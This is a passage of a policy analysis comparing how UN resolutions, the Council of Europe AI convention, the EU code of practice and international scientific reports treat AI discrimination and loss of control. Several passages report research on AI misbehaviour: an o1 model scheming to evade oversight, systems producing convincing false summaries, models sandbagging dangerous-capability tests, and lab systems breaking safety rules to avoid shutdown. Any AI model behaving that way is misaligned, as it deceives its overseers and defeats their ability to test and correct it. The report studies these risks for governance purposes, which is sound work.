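The effect on discussion of loss of control is harder to predict, because the subject could come up under safe systems or under human oversight. People who want it addressed would have two chances to raise it, but participants in each discussion could also leave it to the other. Neither discrimination nor loss of control appears in the headings of these three themes.

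### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The Advisory Body's report came out the same month as the Compact. The UN Secretary-General had formed the group in October 2023, and its members served in a personal capacity. They considered a comprehensive list of AI risks "a fool's errand" because the technology and its uses change so quickly. They sorted risks by who or what could suffer: individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment.

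Their main reason was that the same risk affects different people differently. A label such as "risk to safety" describes what might go wrong, but they wanted policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. For example, they said that rules written for users in general might overlook how an addictive product affects a child's development.

Discrimination appears twice in this system, under individuals as a threat to human dignity and under politics and society as unfair treatment of groups. Loss of control has no entry. The nearest entries are the stability of financial systems and critical infrastructure, and "loss of human autonomy", which is about people's ability to make their own choices. Elsewhere in the report, the Advisory Body acknowledged that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution".

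The gap is partly due to the method of asking who is vulnerable, which works well when a harm falls on some people more than others, as in Sweden. If a system escaped human control on a very large scale, the answer might be everyone, which doesn't help a policymaker choose whom to protect first. The approach can still cover catastrophes, though. A poor country with few security experts would probably find it harder than a rich one to recover from an AI-assisted attack on its power grid.

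The Advisory Body also commissioned a poll of 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. The experts said how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

| Harm | Experts concerned or very concerned |
| --- | --- |
| Damage to information integrity | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% |
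| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | Under 50% |

These figures support giving discrimination a prominent place, but they are weak evidence for leaving out loss of control. An expert who thought a runaway system would be the worst possible AI disaster could still expect no change within 18 months and answer "not concerned". The period ended in November 2025, three months before an agent deleted Yue's email. Still, among respondents very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected AI agents to be among the most surprising or significant influences on AI risk.

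The experts' answers also varied by region and gender, which the Advisory Body took as a reason to include more people in defining risks. Of the 188 experts who gave a meaningful answer about who was likely to be harmed, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. The few countries that host leading AI laboratories might well have listed different priorities.

### The military exclusion

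UN talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. By September 2024, 120 states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the Advisory Body, and the Secretary-General wanted negotiations finished by 2026. The United States was promoting its own non-binding declaration on military AI, which 54 countries backed.

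The General Assembly's AI resolutions leave out military AI, and the exclusion has become more explicit. In resolution 78/265, the exclusion is part of the definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The resolution's call to stop using systems that violate human rights does not contain that phrase, so a lawyer could argue that the call covers military systems too. Resolution 78/311 closes this loophole for its own provisions by stating that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.

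The text of resolution 79/325 changed in the same way during negotiations. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. By the fourth draft, in July 2025, the text explicitly limited the resolution, the panel and the Dialogue to that domain.

Excluding military AI leaves out both discrimination and loss of control. For example, a targeting system might mistake civilians for fighters more often when they belong to one ethnic group, or a drone might keep attacking after its operator recalls it. Both systems could kill people, but they fall outside the resolutions' definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The nine rights groups argued that such standards should apply to military AI at least as much as to civilian AI. They also pointed out that there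 is no standard for telling the two apart when a system has both uses. A border agency and an army might use the same image-recognition model, for example.

There are practical arguments for handling military AI separately. Arms negotiators know the laws of war, and governments with powerful militaries might have blocked a resolution that applied to their weapons. But the military exclusion does not explain why the resolutions have no provision on loss of control. A civilian model that copies itself to other machines or helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon is within their scope.

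The Advisory Body covered civilian and military AI in the same report. It called for "clear red lines" against unlawful military uses, including letting AI select and attack targets autonomously. It could do so partly because the report needed only a majority consensus of its members and did not need any government's approval.

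## Legal obligations in Europe: the Council of Europe convention and the EU code

None of the UN resolutions is legally binding. Europe has two texts with legal weight, each focused on one kind of harm. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI imposes duties on discrimination but none on loss of control. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models must always assess loss of control, but they decide whether discrimination is a large enough risk to require the same assessment.

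### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). Eleven non-member states had joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

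Under Article 10 of the convention, each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure that AI activities respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination. It must also have measures to reduce inequalities, with the goal of "fair, just and equitable outcomes". Both duties are binding, but the word "maintain" means a government can meet them with laws it already has. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024) confirms that the provisions are meant to make existing human rights obligations work for AI, and that none is meant to create new ones.

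The convention mostly adds procedural requirements. Under article 16, parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use. Under article 14, people must be able to complain and must get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed". Article 26 requires independent oversight bodies with adequate powers and resources.

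These rules fit the Swedish benefits model well, because Försäkringskassan is a public authority and the drafters named welfare benefits among the uses they had in mind. The agency's refusal to release data would have been hard to reconcile with article 14. It could have answered that human investigators made the decisions, and each party to the convention defines "substantially informed" for itself. But the drafters also listed automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, among the ways bias enters a system, so the investigators' involvement is not a complete defence.

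The convention requires each party only to "assess the need" for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure against uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides which uses are incompatible and what to do about them, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about emotion recognition and both comply. In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly went further and asked for an end to the use of certain systems, but its request was not binding.

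### Security, research and private companies

The convention covers ordinary policing but not national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. According to CAIDP, a non-profit that works on AI policy, civil society groups warned during the negotiations that the security exemption could help authoritarian governments. One alternative they proposed was to let governments cite national security only as a ground for restricting rights, and to require them to show that any restriction was necessary and proportionate.

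If a biased model had picked someone for surveillance, the groups' version would have required the government to justify the restriction under the convention. The government must still respect other human rights law under the final text, but the convention's rules on testing, documentation and complaints do not apply.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This makes sense for discrimination, since a hiring model doesn't reject applicants until it is in use, but less sense for loss of control, because a model could evade its developers before release. A government could argue that testing such a model could interfere with human rights, but only if it accepted that the model might escape control.

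The convention fully covers private companies only when they act for public authorities. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

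Each party must declare which approach it will take to private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's rules to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Since private companies build nearly all frontier models and sell most hiring tools, this choice affects both catastrophic risk and fairness harms. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry could ratify the treaty and rely largely on voluntary commitments like those from Seoul.

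### One sentence on control

No article of the convention mentions loss of control, weapons or catastrophic harm, although the drafters took the G7 code into account and drew on the Bletchley Declaration. The closest is Article 12, on reliability, which requires parties to take measures "as appropriate". These "could include" requirements on quality and security.

The explanatory report's comments on procedural safeguards also say that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee that a system has "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its operator. Such a constraint might have saved Summer Yue's email. If the email software had required her approval for each deletion, the agent would have needed that approval even after it lost her instruction.

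The sentence in the explanatory report has little legal force, because its verb is "should" and the Council of Europe states that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The sentence also appears in a discussion of AI systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights, which is a very different case from a model copying itself to other machines.

Amoroso (2025) explains in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that drafts of the treaty itself once provided for human oversight. The first draft, from June 2022, included a right to human review of AI decisions affecting people's rights. Negotiators had removed that right by July 2023, and a duty to offer people the option of dealing with a human by December. In the final round, they also deleted a bracketed phrase recognising the importance of human review.

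The United States reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement, but no public record confirms this because the drafting group met in private. Critics saw the deletion of a right to human involvement as part of a trade to win signatures from outside Europe. If so, the negotiators accepted weaker protections in exchange for more signatories. The deletion most directly affected fairness, since the right would have helped people contest automated decisions. It also removed the wording that people worried about loss of control could most easily have built on.

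Amoroso argues that governments must still ensure human oversight, because general human rights law obliges them to protect people actively. This argument is stronger in the case of a wrongly flagged parent than in the case of loss of control. The parent can point to a specific decision and injury, whereas the public would need protection from a runaway system before anyone had been hurt.

### Two of the five ratifications needed

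By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. No EU member state has signed separately.

The treaty is not yet in force and needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026), and the Council of Europe listed no further ratification in its November update.

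Only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards the three Council of Europe members that must ratify the convention, because the EU is not a member. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if three more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not apply until 1 April 2027.

Once the convention applies, each party must report on its measures to a conference of all the parties within two years, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no court, so a person treated unfairly by an AI system would depend on national courts and oversight bodies, or on existing human rights courts.

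### Bans for some harms, risk management for others

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is directly binding on companies and public authorities. Its strictest part, as adopted, banned eight practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of facial images, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Campaigners often call these bans "red lines". They mainly protect individual rights, and none covers systems that escape human control. Separate rules will apply to high-risk systems, such as those companies use for hiring or public authorities use to decide on benefits.

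Loss of control comes under another part of the Act, on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires companies that provide these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

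The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives those companies a detailed way to comply. They can choose whether to sign it, but they must meet the duties in article 55 either way. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code therefore has more legal weight than the G7's, although both are voluntary.

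### How discrimination moved down the list

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a second list of risks for companies to consider, while loss of control remained a risk that every company had to assess. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and the drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. The code would therefore not give companies a common set of figures to report on either harm.

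The final text of the EU code, published in July 2025, has four "specified" risks that companies must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks in five areas, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as public health, safety, public security, societal well-being and fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination.

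| Step in the final code | Loss of control | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying the risk | Automatic | The company considers whether its model could cause it, studies its nature and sources, and decides whether it is systemic |
| Scenarios, model evaluations and risk estimates | Always | Only if the company has identified it as systemic |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and reducing it if not | Always | Only if the company has identified it as systemic |

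The final text of the code is somewhat stronger on rights than the third draft, because companies now have to go through the identification process. The code then applies the same basic procedure to any risk that a company identifies as systemic. Most of the unequal treatment of risks therefore comes from the company's own decision about which risks are systemic.

Suppose a company finds that employers widely use its general-purpose model to shortlist job applicants. It puts discrimination on its initial list of risks and looks at incident reports and research. If it concludes that the bias is no worse than in older hiring software, it can decide that the risk is not systemic and skip the remaining steps. The company cannot dismiss loss of control this way. Even if its engineers think the model is far too weak to evade anyone, the company has to evaluate the model and explain the result.

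### Should companies always have to assess discrimination?

Rights organisations, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected to the third draft of the EU code because it made assessing rights risks optional. The final text only partly addresses this objection, since a company must consider these risks but can still decide not to assess them further.

The drafters' best defence for treating discrimination differently from loss of control is the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the Act, such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs called this the core of the definition. They wanted the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Loss of control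 fits that reading because a weak model is unlikely to evade its operators, but discrimination fits it badly because less capable models also discriminate. Försäkringskassan's model, for example, was far from the frontier and flagged too many women.

But the same definition includes negative effects on fundamental rights. The code also cites recital 110 of the Act as part of the legal basis for identifying risks, and that recital mentions harmful bias and discrimination in a passage that closely follows the G7 code's longer list. Harmful manipulation is also on the compulsory list, although people used much simpler software to manipulate each other long before frontier models.

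The drafters could reply that more capable models are likely to be more persuasive, while there is no similar reason to expect them to discriminate more. That distinction is reasonable for bias in a single decision. It is less convincing when thousands of employers rely on the same model, because an applicant it wrongly rejects once may face the same error from each of them. Lawyers could easily disagree about whether this risk is "specific" to advanced capabilities or only to a model's popularity.

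Ease of measurement doesn't justify the code's ranking of risks, since bias in hiring is easier to measure than a model's ability to copy itself. A good test result for one use may not carry over to another, which is a reason to test the most common uses. The code's precautionary principle gives particular importance to risks for which the data are poor.

Some evidence also suggests that the same safeguards could address both fairness harms and catastrophic risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts in fields including AI safety, weapons, and discrimination and bias. Of 27 possible measures, three stood out: sharing information about incidents and security, pre-release outside audits, and pre-release risk assessments. The survey measured opinions rather than results, but it gives little reason to think discrimination needs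 an entirely different procedure.

### The argument from existing law

Another reason to leave discrimination off the compulsory list is that it is already illegal. The explanatory report on the convention cites six EU equality directives, which cover race, employment, self-employment, goods and services, and social security. The one on equal treatment of women and men in social security dates from 1979. The code's drafters wrote that other EU laws complement the code, so a company that leaves discrimination out of its systemic risk assessment must still obey the laws against it. No comparable body of law covers loss of control, so a new code can add more there.

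The argument also sensibly places responsibility on the organisation that uses the model. An employer or benefits agency knows how it uses a model, who its applicants are and what happens to them, while the developer often knows none of this. A compulsory bias assessment in the EU code would not have covered the Swedish model, because the code does not apply to such systems.

However, equality law depends heavily on someone noticing the discrimination. The convention's drafters acknowledged that people may not know that an AI system has harmed their rights, or may lack the information to act. PACE's equality committee has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". Sweden had equality law throughout the years when Försäkringskassan used its model, but it still took a newsroom to expose the problem.

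Existing law is therefore a good reason to give users of AI the main responsibility for discrimination, but it doesn't justify letting developers skip testing. An employer can measure the bias in its own shortlists, but it usually cannot examine the training data or retrain the model. If the developer has not tested for bias, each employer has to discover the same fault separately.

The convention may make this gap more important. When the EU ratified it, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. The treaty's equality duties will therefore reach model developers partly through the AI Act, whose main code lets developers decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

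### Enforcement from August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission the power to fine the companies that provide these models only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is far stronger follow-up than anything in the G7 or summit texts.

The code is likely to work better for loss of control than for discrimination. Companies that use it must give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and report on what they have done. If a company has not evaluated its model for loss of control, the omission will be obvious. But if it has considered discrimination and decided that the risk is not systemic, officials have to show that its judgement was wrong. To do that, they need evidence about how people use the model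 and a view on what "specific" means.

In July 2025 the code's chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They also recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years. A review in 2027 could move discrimination to the compulsory list without changing the Act, if the Commission accepted the broader reading of "systemic risk".

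## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The scientists who assess AI for governments have also treated loss of control and discrimination differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had a chapter on each. A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the chapter on loss of control, dropped the one on bias, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) covered both harms, but with far less space for discrimination than in the first safety report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety reports and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

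### Two malfunctions in one report

The safety reports go back to the Bletchley summit, where governments backed a shared scientific assessment of frontier AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already listed biased outputs among present harms and humanity losing control of AI among the worst possible outcomes. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full report of January 2025, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. China and the United States each nominated one adviser.

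The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends, and the report lists three: unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. It devotes eight pages to bias and ten to loss of control.

The bias chapter mostly describes harm that researchers have observed. For example, models that screen CVs often favoured white women's names over Black women's, and in some tests Black men's names did worst. Language models also responded differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English. Bias can enter at nearly every stage, from collecting data to using a model in a setting its developers never planned for. Developers can rebalance the training data, change the training process or correct the outputs, but none of these methods is reliable, and some create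 new problems. Google's Gemini generated images of ethnically diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, possibly because its developers had tried to make its images more diverse.

The experts defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Summer Yue's email agent would not qualify, because she stopped it. In January 2025 the experts called such scenarios hypothetical and agreed that existing systems could not cause them. They disagreed about how likely loss of control was over the following several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

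The case for worrying has two steps. First, AI systems would need certain capabilities, such as deceiving people, copying themselves and getting around oversight. Testers commissioned by OpenAI reported that its o1 model could do simple scheming, which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight. Second, a system would have to use these capabilities, either because someone told it to or because training had given it an unintended goal.

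Two experiments show how training can go wrong. In one, people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write increasingly false but convincing ones, some with fake quotations. In the other, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin always started in the same place, so the system learned to go there, and it ignored the coin when they moved it.

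Neither system was trying to escape human control. The argument that a system with a wrong goal would resist being shut down relies heavily on mathematical models. Their core idea is that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere. But the experts pointed out that some key models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way. One chapter therefore documents existing harm, while the other presents a partly tested argument about future systems.

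"Malfunction" is an imperfect label for both bias and loss of control. A biased hiring model may be doing what its buyer wants. Loss of control can also be deliberate, since one person could instruct a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests.

The grouping is still useful because the causes overlap. Both chapters trace problems to the human feedback used in training, which can introduce bias if the group of raters is too narrow and reward deception if the raters are rushed. Bengio and the other experts also described "passive" loss of control, in which people stop checking an AI system's decisions because they trust or cannot follow them. The experts noted that this version had received particularly little study. The concern draws on research into automation bias, which the Council of Europe convention's drafters also counted among the sources of discrimination.

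### "Emerging risks" and a footnote

The second edition, published in February 2026, covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". In a footnote, they explain that the 2025 edition "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The malfunctions category now covers only reliability and loss of control. The new edition also drops the earlier chapters on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, which are not named in the footnote.

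The authors give three reasons for narrowing the report's scope. They say the change followed "extensive consultation", though they do not explain who asked for it. They argue that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including the UN panel's. They support their choice by citing the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out frontier risks while also recognising human rights and fairness.

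The argument from uncertainty is the strongest of the three. Governments can learn about discrimination from court cases, equality bodies and decades of research, but they have few independent sources on what the most capable models might do.

However, the report's definition does not clearly exclude bias. It covers risks that are already causing documented harm, so bias is not too old a problem to qualify, and the 2025 edition reported that researchers were finding new and subtler forms of it. The new edition also keeps the chapter on reliability. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the malfunctions in the new edition include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice. Weaker models make all of these mistakes too, so the mistakes are no more specific to frontier models than bias is.

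The argument about the UN panel was premature. The General Assembly set up the panel in resolution 79/325 in August 2025, but its members took up their appointments only in February 2026, the month the report's second edition came out, and first met in March. Bengio and colleagues therefore left bias to a body that had not yet decided what to cover.

### The institute behind the safety reports

The UK government provides much of the support for the safety reports. According to its web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat, and the UK would keep providing one until countries agreed on a long-term international home. The 2026 edition refers to the institute as the UK AI Security Institute.

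The government changed the institute's name in February 2025, about two weeks after the first edition came out. At Bletchley it had explicitly included bias in the institute's remit. When it announced the new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on the most serious risks, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud.

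The host institute dropped bias as a topic in February 2025, and the report it supports did the same a year later. The timing suggests that the institute may have influenced the report, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the change. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing group had full discretion over the content. Deborah Raji and Hoda Heidari, who both study fairness, were in that group in 2025 but not in 2026. However, the 2026 group included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of 3,555 ethics and safety papers.

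The institute's change probably matters more than the report's. Other scientists can write about bias if the safety report does not cover it. A government team that can test advanced models is harder to replace, because companies decide which outsiders get access to those models.

### Forty members and three months

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, according to the United Nations (2026). They must summarise existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of non-military AI, without recommending policies. They must publish a report every year and can add briefs on particular subjects. Eight of the 40 come from African countries, whereas three of the 30 countries that nominated advisers for the 2025 safety report were African.

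The two bodies are not fully independent. Five of the UN panel's members worked on the 2025 safety report: Bengio, Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the safety report's advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the 2026 safety report several times. Their agreement about loss of control is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

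The panel produced its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting. The report covers seven areas, from AI science to governance, and fairness harms and catastrophic risk both come up in several of them. Under human rights, the panel warns that biased AI can lead to discrimination, often against women, children and racial minorities. Under security, it lists bias, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and loss of control as prominent "alignment risks". Here the panel treats discrimination as a case of AI departing from what people want, as the OECD does in its entry on "misaligned objectives".

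The panel gives language much more attention. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the data and other foundations they need for meaningful inclusion. It also reports recent studies that found the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages was not narrowing.

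The panel warns that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". It reports that some agents already violate instructions, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down.

The executive summary includes that warning but does not mention discrimination by AI systems. The word "bias" appears there only where the panel promises to avoid undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. The summary does cover other unequal harms, such as sexual deepfakes of women and children, and it notes that many harms fall mostly on disadvantaged people. UN News' *‘The science is here’*, a report on the launch, also includes a warning about control but none about discriminatory systems. The summary of the 2025 safety report had a separate entry on bias that named "discriminatory outcomes", so an official who read only the summaries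 would have learned more about discrimination from the safety report.

### The evidence for two findings

The panel finds growing evidence that badly designed or tested AI systems "can contribute to unjust and discriminatory outcomes". It cites three papers, which examine how companies try to reduce bias in hiring tools, whether explanations of a model's decisions help people detect discrimination, and how to test generative AI for discrimination. All three are mainly about finding or reducing discrimination and do little to establish how common it is. Elsewhere the panel cites a study of consumer lending and a review of racial disparities in healthcare, but it gives no figures from either.

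The finding is correct, since the Swedish benefits model alone proves that AI "can" contribute to discrimination. But a government can learn very little from the finding about which uses are worst or how large the gaps are. The 2025 bias chapter was more useful because it described who fared worse in particular tests.

The finding on control is harder to document because it claims that something does not exist. When the panel repeats the finding in the section on governance, it cites only *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and three colleagues about designing AI systems that let people correct them. A paper from 2015 can show that the problem was known then, but not that it was still unsolved in 2026.

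The panel's better evidence is in its section on testing. It cites research in which models recognised that they were being tested, and other research in which they deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. If a model can do both, a good test result does not prove that people can control it. The laboratory cases of systems resisting shutdown also count against any claim that current methods are reliable. They do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Bengio cautioned in 2025 that researchers had mainly used artificial settings to study deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its overseers' goals.

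Even if no reliable method exists, loss of control is not necessarily likely. The United Nations panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act. The panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, but it does not repeat the 2025 safety report's account of how widely experts disagree about this risk.

The panel's evidence on language is better than its evidence for either of these findings. It describes a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The system translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and told patients that they had received intravenous "insecticides" instead of antibiotics. Any Tigrinya speaker can check these errors, and the danger to patients is obvious. The errors provide less evidence about discrimination like that in the Swedish case, where a system works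 as the agency intended but treats some groups worse.

### Better experts or a stronger institution?

The safety report's authors presented the division of labour as complementary. So far the two bodies have covered the divided subjects unevenly.

| Subject | Safety report, January 2025 | Safety report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Ten-page chapter | Eight-page chapter | Passages in several sections |
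| Bias and discrimination | Eight-page chapter | No chapter | A few sentences in several sections |
| Language exclusion | Part of the bias chapter | No chapter | Parts of two sections and a case study |
| Environment | Chapter | No chapter | Short passages, with a separate brief planned |
| Privacy | Chapter | No chapter | Passages on surveillance and data collection |
| Copyright | Chapter | No chapter | Passing mentions |

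The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope and the UN panel did not, so both now cover loss of control, but only the UN panel's general report covers discrimination.

The panel's coverage of language is the best evidence that a separate body can bring better experts to a subject. Anna Korhonen, a panel member, co-wrote the study of AI's "global linguistic hierarchy" that the panel relies on for several claims. Another member, Tuka Alhanai, co-wrote a study on improving language models for African languages. There would have been less reason to recruit either of them for a report on frontier capabilities.

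There is no comparable gain on discrimination yet. The panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and perhaps on particular sectors such as the courts, but has announced none on discrimination or loss of control. A brief on the courts could cover biased sentencing tools, but probably not hiring or welfare benefits. Neither body adequately covers copyright, either. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a mostly favourable analysis, lists it among the subjects that need further study.

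The panel had only three months, so it would be unfair to judge it on this report alone. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. A full chapter on discrimination in that report would make the division of labour much easier to defend.

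There is less evidence about funding. The UN panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation, for contributions that made its work possible, but it does not publish the amounts. Fudan University notes that many international bodies meant to serve poorer countries still depend on rich governments and a few foundations. A government institute and Mila support the safety report.

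The UN panel names 21 people in its secretariat, including nine rapporteurs, most of them from other UN bodies, while the 2026 safety report names 14, so staff numbers do not show that the panel is poorer. The clearest differences are in time and security. Planning for the second safety report began a year before publication, and its host has promised to keep supporting it, while the panel has two people working on fundraising and logistics. This supports the view that the institution covering frontier risks is more secure, though not necessarily better funded.

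As with the EU code, existing anti-discrimination laws and institutions are a good reason to give loss of control a specialised report, but a weaker reason to drop bias from it. Equality bodies and courts mostly deal with individual cases and have little capacity to examine general-purpose models.

Some problems also involve both fairness and catastrophic risk. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Speakers of those languages therefore get worse protection, and anyone with a translation tool could get around the safeguards by putting a dangerous request to a model in one of those languages. Fairness researchers and weapons specialists could both use the same tests, run in many languages, but they could easily miss this if they worked on separate reports.

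## Red lines: one term, several lists

Campaigners who want firmer commitments than governments have accepted so far often ask for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that states prohibit outright. Different groups have applied the term to very different harms. European experts used it in 2018 mainly for surveillance, scoring and weapons. Rights groups used it in 2021 for policing, borders and welfare, and scientists used it in 2024 for AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their designers. The largest campaign to use the term, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, has not settled on a list.

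### The EU expert group

In 2018 the European Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Two of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define what nobody in Europe should do with the technology. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the pair's candidates included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

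A leaked early draft had a section on "Red Lines for the application of AI", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's briefing. By the time the group published a draft in December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI". The draft lists five concerns:

- identifying people without their consent
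- covert AI systems, which people may mistake for humans
- mass scoring of citizens without consent and contrary to fundamental rights
- lethal autonomous weapons
- "potential longer-term concerns", with artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and unsupervised, self-improving general AI as examples

This list included both harms to rights and an early version of the concern about loss of control, but not discrimination. The experts instead made non-discrimination one of ten general requirements for trustworthy AI, alongside privacy, robustness and safety.

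The final guidelines of April 2019 do not contain the expression "red lines". Metzinger (2019) had complained in *AI at the service of society*, his slides from that March, that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". He and Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, blamed industry, which held half the seats, counting lobbying associations.

The section on longer-term concerns was also removed, but this time the pressure came from the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote remained, noting that many members considered such risks unrealistic.

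Klöver and Fanta relied heavily on members who had lost the argument, and the lobbyist whom Pachl blamed did not comment. If their account is right, combining the harms gave the list two sets of opponents, companies that disliked firm prohibitions of any kind and some ethicists who disliked the speculative risks. The umbrella term "trustworthy AI" survived, and the OECD adopted it a month later.

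### Five uses to ban or restrict

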